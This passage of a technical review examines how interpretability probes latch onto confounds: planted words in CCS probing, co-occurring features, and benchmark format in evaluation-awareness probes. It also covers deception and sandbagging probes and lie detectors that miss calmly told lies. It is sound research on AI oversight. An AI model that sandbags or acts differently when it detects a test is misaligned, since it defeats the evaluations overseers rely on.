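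The presence of the word mattered more than its hostility. On ARC-Easy, core activation fell by 32% to 42% whatever the word was. Similarly, neutral filler caused most of the loss that researchers had measured after irrelevant sentences. Variant activation on ARC-Easy rose with hostility, but a random word raised it more than an insult did. The shifts were small compared with the variation between nodes, at most about a tenth of a standard deviation.

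The graphs may also trace different answers, which can change a node's influence. When the models were limited to one-token replies, adding a random word lowered Gemma's accuracy from 24.4% to 15.7% across the three tests. With free-form replies, most differences in accuracy were not statistically significant.

Calling the stable nodes "core" also suggests more than the experiment shows. A feature that detects a question about forests will be active whichever word comes at the end, even if it contributes nothing to the reasoning.

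### Averaging over phrasings

Researchers who want one explanation for several phrasings have to decide how to combine the graphs. Friedman and Song's main method is to edit a fact in a model, for example so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris, and look for features whose role in the graph changes. They also released a tool that combines these results over several phrasings of the same fact, but they have not yet evaluated it.

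A word can appear at a different position in each phrasing, so the tool adds up a feature's scores over all positions in a prompt. It divides the total by the prompt's median score, which keeps one phrasing from dominating, and discards features that become more active in some phrasings and less active in others. It then combines the remaining scores with a power mean:

[(1/m) Σₚ Φ(p)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where m is the number of phrasings and Φ(p) is the feature's score on phrasing p. An exponent ρ of 1 gives the ordinary average. Friedman and Song offer two others, ½ for a "breadth" score and 2 for a "peak" score. The invented features below show the effect over four phrasings.

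| Feature | Scores | ρ = ½ (breadth) | ρ = 1 (average) | ρ = 2 (peak) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 20, 0, 0, 0 | 1.25 | 5 | 10 |

For B, an exponent of ½ gives 0.25, because the square root of 4 is 2, the average over four phrasings is 0.5, and 0.5 squared is 0.25. An exponent of 2 gives 2, because the average of the squares is 16/4 = 4, and the square root of 4 is 2. The ordinary average ranks A and B equally, so the exponent alone determines whether the broad feature or the strong one ranks first.

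The breadth score favors features that recur across phrasings but does not require recurrence. If a feature has equal scores on some phrasings and zero on the rest, an exponent of ½ multiplies its ordinary average by the share of phrasings in which it appears. C appears in a quarter of them, so its score is 5 × ¼ = 1.25, which still beats A. Any feature that scored above 16 on a single phrasing would also beat A. A researcher who wants only recurring features would also need to set a minimum number of phrasings in which a feature must appear.

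Ranking features by how many phrasings they appear in can mislead if a model uses different circuits for different templates. A feature that is essential to one template could rank low, as if it were an accident of wording.

### Subtracting a neutral query

Another approach is to keep the context fixed and compare the question with an unrelated one. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, used this to find which part of a long system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation) mattered for a reply. They trained features on the average activation over each turn, so their graphs have nodes for turns instead of tokens.

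Their system prompt for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct had 12 paragraphs, each with a different instruction, such as showing the steps in math problems or declining to discuss politics. They treated the paragraphs as separate turns. They wrote eight queries that should each make one paragraph relevant, and for each query measured what share of the system prompt's total attribution came from that paragraph. They then subtracted the paragraph's share for a neutral query, which asked the model to tell the reader whatever it liked in a few sentences.

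| Query | Relevant paragraph | Share with neutral query | Change with actual query |
|---|---|---|---|
| What's your name and who created you? | Identity | 20.2% | +1.8 points |
| A message expressing hopelessness | Crisis hotline | 6.2% | +1.0 |
| What is 347 multiplied by 28? | Math | 6.2% | +0.8 |
| A question about the coming election | Politics | 8.5% | +0.6 |
| A request for a sonnet | Poetry | 4.4% | +0.4 |
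| A question about fish near coral reefs | Marine biology | 13.8% | +0.3 |

The two queries not shown, about a recipe and a recent event, each raised the relevant paragraph's share by 0.5 points. The baseline matters because shares differ much more between paragraphs than they change with the query. With the multiplication question, the math paragraph's share was 7.0%, about a third of the identity paragraph's share with the neutral query. Ranking paragraphs by raw share would probably have put identity first for almost any question.

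All eight changes were positive, and the same was true when Der and colleagues used two other kinds of feature. But increases of less than one point are hard to interpret without knowing how much the shares vary from one neutral query to another. It would also help to know whether the relevant paragraph gained more than the other 11.

Some of the gain could come from shared words, since the poetry paragraph mentions sonnets and the politics paragraph mentions elections. Shared words can't explain all of it, because the multiplication question has no important words in common with the math paragraph, and its gain was twice that of the sonnet request. A shared topic is harder to rule out. A question about the history of mathematics would be a useful comparison, because it shares the topic but does not call for showing steps.

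Friedman and Song used a closer comparison to filter their results. Over 500 edits, 94.4% of the nodes in the edited models' graphs counted as newly active. They then measured how much activations changed on prompts that the edit should not affect, which were about other subjects with the same original answer, such as other things located in Paris. Only 14.0% of nodes had a change larger than nearly all the changes on those prompts.

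### When every phrasing shares a topic

Comparing several phrasings of a question filters out features tied to one version's words, but not those tied to what all the versions share. Five phrasings of a question about the capital of Texas are all questions about American geography, so features for being a question and for American geography will recur as reliably as features for finding a capital. Averaging the gradients of several queries to trace a behavior to training data has the same limitation.

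A feature can also recur because of the research method. One feature ranked among the 15 most affected in 12 of 25 factual edits, although most of the facts were unrelated. It was active in the layers that the editing technique modifies, so Friedman and Song suspect it reflects the edit itself. Another feature recurred in only four edits, all involving facts about France, so it is more likely to represent knowledge about France.

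Palit and colleagues also built attribution graphs, but to explain a probe's score instead of a token's logit. They trained probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness, and built graphs for 100 different texts per concept. The features that best predicted each probe's score appeared in these graphs 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. They take this as evidence of a stable core for each concept. But beating a random feature is easy, because most features are inactive on most texts, and a feature that rarely appears could hardly predict a score across 100 of them.

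The most informative sentiment feature appeared in 87 of 100 cases but fired almost equally on positive and negative texts. Palit and colleagues conclude that it detects the type of text, here film reviews, rather than the sentiment. They could tell because their data included both positive and negative reviews. With only positive reviews, the feature's frequency would have looked like strong evidence of a mechanism for positive sentiment.

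A feature from the reasoning graphs is harder to interpret. It appeared for 71 prompts that required several steps of reasoning and for none that required only recalling a fact, but it responds to comparisons such as "formal or casual". The two kinds of prompt came from different datasets, so they differed in phrasing as well as in the need for reasoning. To separate these two differences, researchers would need recall questions phrased as comparisons, such as "Is Lyon in France or Italy?", and reasoning questions without comparisons.

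## Probes trained where two features always occur together

A probe can learn to detect any feature that separates the texts in its training data, including one the researcher never considered. In an early demonstration, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) randomly added either "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt about whether a film review was positive or negative (*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*). Probes that had detected the sentiment of the original reviews often detected the added word instead.

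These probes were unsupervised, meaning researchers trained them without giving them the right answers. The researchers hoped to find out what a model believes about questions that people cannot answer reliably.

### A loss that any feature can satisfy

Farquhar and colleagues mainly examined Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022. CCS turns each question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activations for both. The most obvious difference between the two is the last word. To remove this difference from the activations, CCS subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each one, does the same for the "No" versions, and rescales the results.

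CCS then trains a linear probe whose output p, between 0 and 1, should represent the probability that a statement is true. For a pair x⁺ and x⁻, the loss is

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term rewards consistency, since the probabilities of a statement and its opposite should add up to 1. The second term rewards confidence, because a probe could otherwise satisfy the first term by always outputting 0.5.

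| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |

The loss doesn't measure truth. For example, a probe could output 1 for the "Yes" version and 0 for the "No" version if the prompt contains "Banana", and the reverse if it contains "Shed". Its loss would be zero because its two outputs always add up to 1 and are fully confident. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the same construction works for any yes-or-no feature of the questions. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe, or even that a linear probe can express it. Both depend on which features are prominent in the activations.

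A planted word can flip a probe's output even though both statements in a pair contain that word. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya et al., 2024) suggests that this is because models also represent combinations of features, such as "positive" together with "Banana". Suppose that, along one direction, the gap between the "positive" and "negative" versions of a prompt is 3 if the prompt contains "Banana" and 1 if it contains "Shed". Subtracting the averages removes the mean gap of 2, which leaves +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed", so a probe can identify the planted word from the sign of the remaining gap.

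### What the probes found

Farquhar and colleagues ran the planted-word test on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and trained each kind of probe from 50 random starting points. With the planted words, the unsupervised probes' accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Two simpler methods, which look for the direction of greatest variation or for clusters in the activations, identified the planted word with high accuracy. The results for CCS varied with the starting point, and many of its probes identified the word 100% of the time.

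The words were planted at random, so every combination of word and sentiment occurred. This gave the data a crossed design, but the unsupervised probes still failed. Crossing helps a supervised probe because following the wrong feature increases its training loss. An unsupervised probe is trained without labels, so crossing only lets the researcher see afterward which feature it followed. Supervised probes worked well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments.

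A more realistic version of the test inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, again at random. The probes then predicted whether Alice liked the film. As Farquhar and colleagues point out, a probe that only checked whether two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" matched would give the same results, so the probes may not have detected her opinion itself.

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, made CCS more stable by replacing its training procedure with a direct calculation that doesn't depend on a random starting point. Accuracy was similar to that of the original. This doesn't settle which feature CCS finds, because the calculation can still pick the wrong one consistently.

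### Cluster-Norm

Laurito and colleagues' fix, Cluster-Norm, takes the mean of the two activations in each pair, clusters the pairs by these means, and then normalizes each cluster separately. Every pair contains one true and one false statement, so truth should cancel out of the means, while the planted word still affects them. In the example above, the average gap is 3 in the "Banana" cluster and 1 in the "Shed" cluster. Subtracting each cluster's own average leaves zero in both, so the probe can no longer use the word.

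The table shows accuracy on sentiment for Mistral-7B. "Top component" is the method that uses the direction of greatest variation.

| Distraction | Probe | Original normalization | Cluster-Norm | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Random words | Top component | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Alice's opinion | Top component | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

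Cluster-Norm helped in three of the four cases, although the supervised probes still performed much better. Laurito and colleagues also found that Alice's opinion misled fewer probes than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. In another of the earlier experiments, Alice gives wrong answers about companies, and Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce its result on any of the three models they tried.

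Cluster-Norm made almost no difference when the whole prompt changed. With or without it, the top-component probe scored 0.66 on true and false claims in a plain prompt, and 0.79 when the prompt introduced the answers as a careful professor's. Each version of the prompt used the same wording for every claim, so there were no groups for Cluster-Norm to separate.

Separate normalization also works only if the distraction varies independently of the truth. If every prompt with "Banana" contained a positive review, the "positive" version would always be the true one in that cluster. Subtracting the cluster's averages would remove information about the truth along with the effect of the planted word.

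In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tried Cluster-Norm on math problems in which a professor endorses one of two solutions, chosen at random. Cluster-Norm did not appreciably improve either CCS or the top-component probe. The endorsement lowered the accuracy of most methods tested by more than 10 percentage points, while extra punctuation usually changed it by less than 5 and a different verb tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the endorsement is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense. But their only evidence for this is the drop in accuracy it is meant to explain, so the explanation needs a separate measure of salience.

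### Which of two features wins

A 2026 experiment measured which of two co-occurring features a classifier relies on. In one test, a researcher trained classifiers to separate Spanish passages containing code from English prose. A classifier can do this perfectly by detecting either the language or the code. The researcher then tested the classifiers on the two missing combinations, Spanish prose and English code, and they sorted these passages by language.

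The experiment compared two main kinds of classifier, both based on the small model Qwen3-1.7B. One was a linear probe on the model's activations, averaged over all tokens in each passage. The other was the model itself, fine-tuned to answer "X" or "Y" when asked which category a passage belonged to. Another language model wrote the passages. Both categories covered the same topics, so the classifiers could not use topic to tell them apart.

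The feature difference measures the outcome of a contest between two features. It is the log-odds in favor of one feature, averaged across the two combinations missing from the training data. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the probability of one class divided by the probability of the other. The probabilities below are invented.

| Test passage | Training class in the same language | Probability of that class | Log-odds toward language |
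|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish prose | Spanish code | 98% | ln(0.98/0.02) = 3.9 |
| English code | English prose | 90% | ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.2 |

The feature difference is the average of 3.9 and 2.2, or about 3.0. A negative number would have meant that the classifier followed code.

The researcher then gave each feature a single strength score s, chosen so that

feature difference between A and B ≈ s(A) − s(B)

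Chess ratings work similarly, in that the gap between two players' ratings predicts the result of a game. Suppose language beats code by 3.0, code beats lying by 4.0, and language beats lying by 6.4. No set of scores fits all three results, because the first two imply that language beats lying by 7.0. The scores with the smallest total squared error are 3.1 for language, 0.3 for code and −3.5 for lying, which predict differences of 2.8, 3.8 and 6.6. Adding the same number to every score would leave these differences unchanged.

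Of the 666 possible pairs of the 37 features, 663 could form all four combinations. Training on each pair both ways (Spanish code against English prose, then English code against Spanish prose) gave 1,326 contests. To test the scores, the researcher left out one pair at a time, recalculated the scores from the rest, and predicted the winner of the missing pair. The prediction was right for 96.5% of pairs with probes and 92.4% with fine-tuning. Passage length and topic were almost useless as predictors. Both features in a missing pair still appeared in many other contests, so the test doesn't show that anyone could predict the strength of a new feature.

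The language of the passage and leetspeak, a style of spelling that replaces letters with digits, were among the strongest features. Both affect nearly every word. Lying, sycophancy (going along with a user's false claim), and the writer's references to being an AI were among the weakest. Harmful advice was also weak in the small model, but it was stronger when the researcher fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter model.

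A researcher trained a classifier on emotional passages containing lies and unemotional passages that were accurate, then tested it on an unemotional passage in which every sentence was false, including a claim that clockwork engines under the Atlantic cause the tides. The classifier grouped this passage with the accurate ones at odds of about 270 to 1 (log-odds of 5.6). A lie detector trained on data like this could appear to work very well but miss lies told calmly.

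### Why probes follow the larger difference in activations

A feature's strength in a probe depended closely on how far the feature moved the averaged activations. A simplified model explains why. Let v_A be the mean activation of passages with feature A minus the mean of passages without it, with feature B balanced across the two groups so that its effect cancels. Define v_B the same way for feature B. The features always occur together in the training data, so the means of the two classes differ by v_A + v_B. A linear probe with a strong penalty on large weights points roughly in that direction.

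A test passage with A but not B lies at (v_A − v_B)/2 from the midpoint between the classes. Its score is therefore

(v_A + v_B) · (v_A − v_B)/2 = (|v_A|² − |v_B|²)/2

The score is positive, and the probe follows A, whenever v_A is longer than v_B. Suppose activations have two dimensions, Spanish moves them by (3, 0) and code moves them by (1, 2). The probe's direction is (4, 2), and the four kinds of passage score as follows:

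| | Code | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 10 | 2 |
| English | −2 | −10 |

The probe separates the training passages, in the top left and bottom right, by a wide margin. It also puts both kinds of test passage on the side that matches their language, but by a much smaller margin. The formula is approximate because the effects of two features don't simply add up in real activations.

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, derive a related bias in probes trained on data where a minority of examples break the correlation. A penalty on large weights favors directions where the activations vary a lot, because a small weight in such a direction is enough to separate the classes. Their remedy is whitening, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction.

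Whitening raised accuracy by 13.5 percentage points on the worst-performing combination of bird and background in a set of photographs where the background usually matched the type of bird. It made no significant difference on natural language inference, where negation words tend to accompany contradictions. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not be a high-variance feature, or that the task may require it. Whitening also gives a probe no way to distinguish the intended feature from the other if the two never occur separately.

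### Naming the feature and adding examples

Activation differences predicted the results of fine-tuning much less well. Fine-tuned models were especially sensitive to small planted marks, such as random strings of characters, that barely changed the average activation over a passage.

Instructions in the prompt also affected which of the two competing features the fine-tuned models used. For example, the researcher asked the model to classify passages by how many specific figures they contained and to ignore everything else. Naming a feature moved the fine-tuned classifier toward it in a large majority of cases, but moved it away from some of the strongest features. With the 27-billion-parameter model, naming the feature worked even when that feature was lying.

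The same instruction hardly affected the probes. It came before the passage, so the model could use it while processing every word, but the activations for the passage barely changed. Fine-tuning can alter how the model uses an instruction to reach its answer, but a probe only reads activations from a fixed model, and it still follows the feature that makes the larger difference in them. Making the weaker feature more extreme also affected probes much less than fine-tuned classifiers, with average shifts of 0.22 and about 3.7 in log-odds. It reversed the result in only one of 663 probe contests.

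Adding one of the missing combinations to the training data was often more effective. For language and code, this could mean adding English code labeled as code. Across all pairs, the addition usually moved the classifier toward the intended feature by 10 to 20, and in 69% of cases it corrected the results on the combination still missing. It failed consistently when the strength gap exceeded about 12.7, mostly for behaviors such as lying. So training on three of the four combinations may not be enough for the behaviors that safety researchers most want to detect.

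AI tools wrote and ran most of the code for this work, and the researcher checked it mainly by reading the AI's reports, running an automated reviewer and confirming that the code reproduced the main numbers. The researcher was most worried about the generated passages, which had received only spot checks. The researcher thought at least one conclusion was probably wrong, but estimated about an 80% chance that the overall story was right. The ranking for probes is probably among the safer results, since it was nearly the same in four other models. The fine-tuning results are less reliable, because when two features were about equally strong, around 40% of the runs produced a classifier that gave almost every passage the same label.

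### What control tasks can and cannot detect

The best-known check on probes addresses a different problem. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a probe finds information that the model has worked out or memorizes the right answer for each word. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. For comparison, they gave each word in the vocabulary the same random label everywhere it appeared and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. These labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can learn them only by memorizing each word's label.

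Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task.

| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The two probes are equally accurate on parts of speech, but the neural network can memorize arbitrary labels, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 points against 31.4), so the first layer may have done better only because it makes each word's identity easier to read.

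Later studies questioned whether the control isolates the probe's own capacity. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for a control task is one that only memorizes, which makes the task unlike natural language. In part-of-speech tagging, "love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but a control task gives it the same random label every time. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe ranked as the least selective, but other tests suggested the opposite. The study attributes the conflict to the assumption that random labels are unrelated to what the model represents. Activations do contain each word's identity, which is enough for a probe to look up the word's random label.

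Even a perfect measure of memorization would not show which of two real features a probe uses. Suppose a linear probe is trained to distinguish Spanish code from English prose, and the control assigns random labels to whole passages. The probe would score close to 100% on new passages of the two original kinds and about 50% on new passages with random labels. Its selectivity, the difference between these scores, would be about 50 points whether it detected code or Spanish. When another feature always accompanies the target, high selectivity therefore does not establish that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property", although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, states that it indicates this.

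A more relevant comparison is with a probe trained on the suspected confound. *Probing the Probes* (2025) trains probes on features that accompany a concept but are not necessary for it, and compares them with ordinary probes for the concept. It finds that ordinary probes are often highly accurate while relying heavily on such features. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, adapts control tasks to probes for evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) by scoring directions that carry no information about evaluation. A crossed test set remains the most direct check if the researcher has thought of the confound.

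### The tokens a probe averages

A probe's result can also depend on which tokens its activations come from. Suppose the language of a response shifts the activation of all 100 of its tokens by 1, while a deceptive answer shifts only the last four, each by 5. Averaged over the whole response, the shift is 1 for language and 0.2 for deception. Averaged over the last four tokens, it is 1 for language and 5 for deception. If both features separated the training classes, a probe would tend to detect language when trained on the whole-response average and deception when trained on the last four tokens.

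The experiment on feature strength showed signs of such a difference. Activation differences at the final token of the prompt, just before the model answered, correlated more strongly with the ranking of features under fine-tuning (0.85) than activation differences averaged over the passage did (0.63).

In another 2026 experiment, a researcher found that the choice of tokens could reverse a result. The researcher had trained probes to detect deception in role-playing dialogues and tested them on sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. In five models, the probes tended to score the deceptive responses as less deceptive than the honest ones. The researcher suspected that format was responsible, because the dialogues were free-form while the sandbagging responses were rigidly formatted answers to multiple-choice questions.

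The researcher replaced each of 912 test responses with one fixed sentence that stated the same chosen answer. One probe used activations averaged over the whole response, and a separately trained probe used the average over the last four tokens. The table gives each probe's AUROC for Llama-3.2-3B. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random deceptive response above a random honest one, so guessing would give 0.5.

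| Tokens averaged | Original response | Fixed sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The same replacement improved one probe's ranking and worsened the other's. The gap between the two changes was 0.400, with a 95% interval of 0.350 to 0.448. It was still 0.395 after the researcher corrected an error in how the code split some of the training responses.

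The experiment does not show that format caused the original reversal. The fixed sentence changed the response's format and length, but it also removed the reasoning that had justified calling the response deceptive. Removing only the formatting tags had not helped in earlier tests on other models. Each average also came from a different probe, so the gap reflects differences in training as well as in the test responses.

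The test data also had a confound. Nearly all the deceptive responses answered questions from one dataset and nearly all the honest ones answered questions from another, so a score based only on the source of the question reached an AUROC of 0.946. The pattern in the table also appeared within each dataset, but the first contained only 29 honest responses and the second only 21 deceptive ones. More honest responses from the first and deceptive responses from the second would show whether the probes were ranking responses by honesty or by the source of the question.

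## Evaluation-awareness probes and the format of benchmark questions

Content and format are also hard to separate in research on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model can tell tests from real use, it could behave well only during tests, and the tests would overstate its safety. Asking a model whether it is being tested suggests to it that it is, so researchers have instead used probes to look for the distinction in its activations. But most tests consist of benchmark questions with a recognizable layout, and a probe may detect only the layout.

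### The 2025 probe studies

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, studied Llama-3.3-70B. They built their main probe from 203 questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation? (A) Yes (B) No". They completed each question once with each answer and recorded the activations at the answer. The probe's direction was the average difference between the two sets. To score a new prompt, they measured how far its activations pointed along that direction, averaged over all its tokens.

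Nguyen and colleagues tested the probe on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, which mixes test questions with real user requests. Its AUROC was 0.816, compared with 0.584 for a classifier based on prompt length and 0.598 for one that counted special characters. The probe also classified between 37% and 100% of the prompts in four deception benchmarks as tests, so they warned that models may already recognize such benchmarks as artificial.

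The training texts are close to minimal pairs, since the two versions of a question share a layout and the researchers balanced the answer letters. But in the published examples, the answer that shows awareness is always "Yes", so the direction may partly represent agreement. Adding questions such as "Is this an ordinary conversation with a user?", where an aware model would answer "No", would separate awareness from agreement.

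*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) used the same training questions on 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. It scored each model by how far the AUROC of its best layer was from 0.5, and found that the score rose with model size. A probe that ranks prompts backward can also score high, because an AUROC of 0.2 counts as much as 0.8. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) repeated the measurement on Phi-3-Medium and found that the AUROC furthest from 0.5 was 0.22. The probe at that layer tended to rate real requests as more test-like than tests.

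The prompt format also affected the scores directly. For one model, GPT-OSS-20B, Chaudhary and colleagues got a substantially higher score with the default chat template than with two alternatives.

### How benchmark questions differ from user messages

Many benchmark questions offer lettered options and use complete, impersonal sentences. By contrast, one of the real user requests in the Situational Awareness Dataset is "could you write me a lecture about Critical path method (CPM)?" Noël trained a classifier on only the words in the dataset's 400 prompts, and it separated test questions from user requests with an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choices" and "would" indicated a test question, while "write" and "me" indicated a user request.

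Length and special characters are therefore weak stand-ins for format, and a probe that beats them may still be detecting format. The word classifier shows that a high score on this dataset could reflect recognition of a test or only of how test questions look. It doesn't show which cue the probe uses, and it had the advantage of training on the dataset's own labels.

Some of the probe's errors also suggest that it relies on format. Nguyen and colleagues found that the probe gave test-like scores to real requests that resembled benchmark problems, such as "Find the three least common values in the given list." The newer *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), which covers six open models of up to 49 billion parameters, also compares real conversations with benchmark questions.

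### Crossing format with purpose

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, built a crossed design with four kinds of prompt:

| | From a test | From a user |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | User messages that a language model rewrote as benchmark questions |
| Conversational format | Opening lines from MuTual, a test of reasoning about dialogues | First messages from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations |

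The median benchmark question was 248 characters long and the median user message was 113, so a probe could have told them apart by length. To prevent this, Devbunova divided the benchmark questions into 30 length bands and drew the same number of user messages from each band. This left 1,076 prompts of each kind with similar lengths.

The model DeepSeek-V3 sorted the user messages by the benchmark they most resembled, then rewrote each suitable one as a multiple-choice question or a math word problem. It was told to preserve the user's intent and not to mention a test. Messages that fit none of the benchmarks were left out, so the rewritten messages also differ somewhat in content from the full set of chats.

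Devbunova trained two probes on activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the last token of each prompt. She trained the standard probe only on the original benchmark questions and user chats, in which format and purpose always go together, and the paired probe on all four kinds of prompt. The table shows how often each probe, at layer 24, classified a prompt as an evaluation.

| Probe | Benchmark questions | Conversational test items | User chats | Reformatted user chats |
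|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Paired | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The standard probe followed the format almost perfectly. If all four groups were the same size, it would be right on about 51% of the prompts, close to the 50% expected by chance. The other layers gave nearly the same results. The training data for the probes separating Spanish code from English prose had the same ambiguity.

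Devbunova also had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite user messages in a formal, impersonal style without adding benchmark structure. The standard probe classified almost none of these as evaluations, which suggests that it was responding to the prompts' structure rather than to formality or DeepSeek's rewriting.

The experiment does not directly test Nguyen and colleagues' main probe, which they trained on answers to yes-or-no questions, not on a contrast between benchmarks and chats. It applies more closely to other probes in their study, including one trained on a contrast between textbook reasoning questions and real user requests.

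It is also debatable whether the standard probe was wrong. Devbunova labels prompts by where they came from, but a model has only the text. A user message with four lettered options looks like a test, and a model that recognized tests could reasonably classify it as one. The opening line of a MuTual dialogue, without the question that normally follows, may contain no sign of a test. Format is therefore legitimate evidence of whether a prompt looks like a test, even if it is incidental to who sent the prompt.

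### What the paired probe may have learned

The paired probe classified 100% of the opening lines as evaluations, which is surprising if those lines contain no sign of a test. One explanation is that it learned to recognize the datasets. All the conversational test items came from MuTual, and all the user chats came from ShareGPT. Among the benchmark-format prompts, DeepSeek had rewritten every user message but none of the real test questions. A probe could therefore have classified nearly every prompt correctly by detecting MuTual's dialogue style and DeepSeek's writing style.

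Testing on new prompts did not rule this out, because every dataset in the test portion also appeared in the training portion. Devbunova split the prompts at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.

A more informative test would apply the paired probe to conversational items from a different benchmark and user chats from a different collection. If the probe labeled most of the new benchmark items as evaluations but few of the new chats, it would have learned something that extends beyond MuTual and ShareGPT. If it labeled both as evaluations at about the same rate, the original 100% probably came from recognizing MuTual.

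One of Devbunova's checks comes close to this test. She ran both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two benchmarks of harmful requests that the probes had not seen in training. Neither probe classified any of them as an evaluation. Devbunova concludes that such probes should not serve as general safety monitors. The result is also evidence against the repair, because the paired probe missed every test item from a new source. This evidence isn't decisive, since many of the prompts are direct requests that a real user could have sent, and their topics differ from those in the training data.

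### When the source and the label are the same

The problem is worse when each category comes from a single dataset. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to identify the type of reasoning a question required. They took 250 questions from each of three benchmarks: LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC-Challenge for generalizing from examples, and αNLI for finding the best explanation. At layer 32 of Qwen3-14B, the probe was right 100% of the time.

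They then used regression to remove everything in the activations that could be predicted from the question's source, its number of answer options and the response's length. The probe's accuracy fell to about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They conclude that the original separation came entirely from format.

But removing the source would have had this effect whatever the probe had detected. Suppose one activation averages 5 on LogiQA questions, 2 on ARC questions and −1 on αNLI questions. Removing the source subtracts each benchmark's average, leaving all three with an average of 0. The difference disappears whether it came from layout or from the type of reasoning, because each benchmark has only one type of reasoning.

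Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure may remove genuine information, and suggest removing only the number of options and the length. The number of options cannot fully explain the probe's accuracy, since the probe still separated LogiQA from ARC almost perfectly and both have four options. Neither the original 100% accuracy nor the fall to 33.5% is evidence about whether the model has separate reasoning mechanisms. Testing several types of reasoning within one benchmark would be more informative.

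### Artifacts of rewriting

Rewriting a prompt to change its format can change other things too. In Devbunova's first version of the reformatted chats, DeepSeek sometimes supplied an answer as well as a question, for example by filling in an "Answer:" field. The standard probe classified 55% to 70% of the chats in that version as evaluations. After Devbunova removed the answers, the rate rose to 94% to 95%.

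The leaked answers made the probe look less dependent on format than it was. One likely reason is that real benchmark questions do not end with their answers, and the probe reads only the last token. Without the check, a reader might have concluded that the probe could partly tell a reformatted user message from a real test question. Other artifacts may have gone unnoticed.

A method called RATE corrects for some of these side effects. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) developed it to study reward models, which score chatbot responses during training. For example, they wanted to know how much a reward model favors positive sentiment. Comparing existing positive and negative responses could be misleading if the negative ones also had more typos. Asking a language model to rewrite each negative response as a positive one doesn't solve the problem, because language models tend to fix typos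 too.

Reber and colleagues therefore rewrite the response a second time, back to its original sentiment, and compare the two rewrites. For a response y that starts out negative, the estimated effect of positive sentiment is

R(Re(y, positive)) − R(Re(Re(y, positive), negative))

where Re is the rewriting step and R is the reward. For a response that starts out positive, the first rewrite makes it negative and the second makes it positive again. In the invented example below, positive sentiment is worth 1 point and fixing the typos is worth 0.5.

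| Version | Sentiment | Typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Negative | Yes | 2.0 |
| Rewrite | Positive | No | 3.5 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Negative | No | 2.5 |

Comparing the rewrite with the original gives an effect of 1.5, which includes the benefit of fixing the typos. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of 1.0.

Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. The side effects of rewriting must not depend on its direction, and they must add to the reward without interacting with the property under study. For example, the estimate could be wrong if fixing typos raised the reward of positive responses more than that of negative ones.

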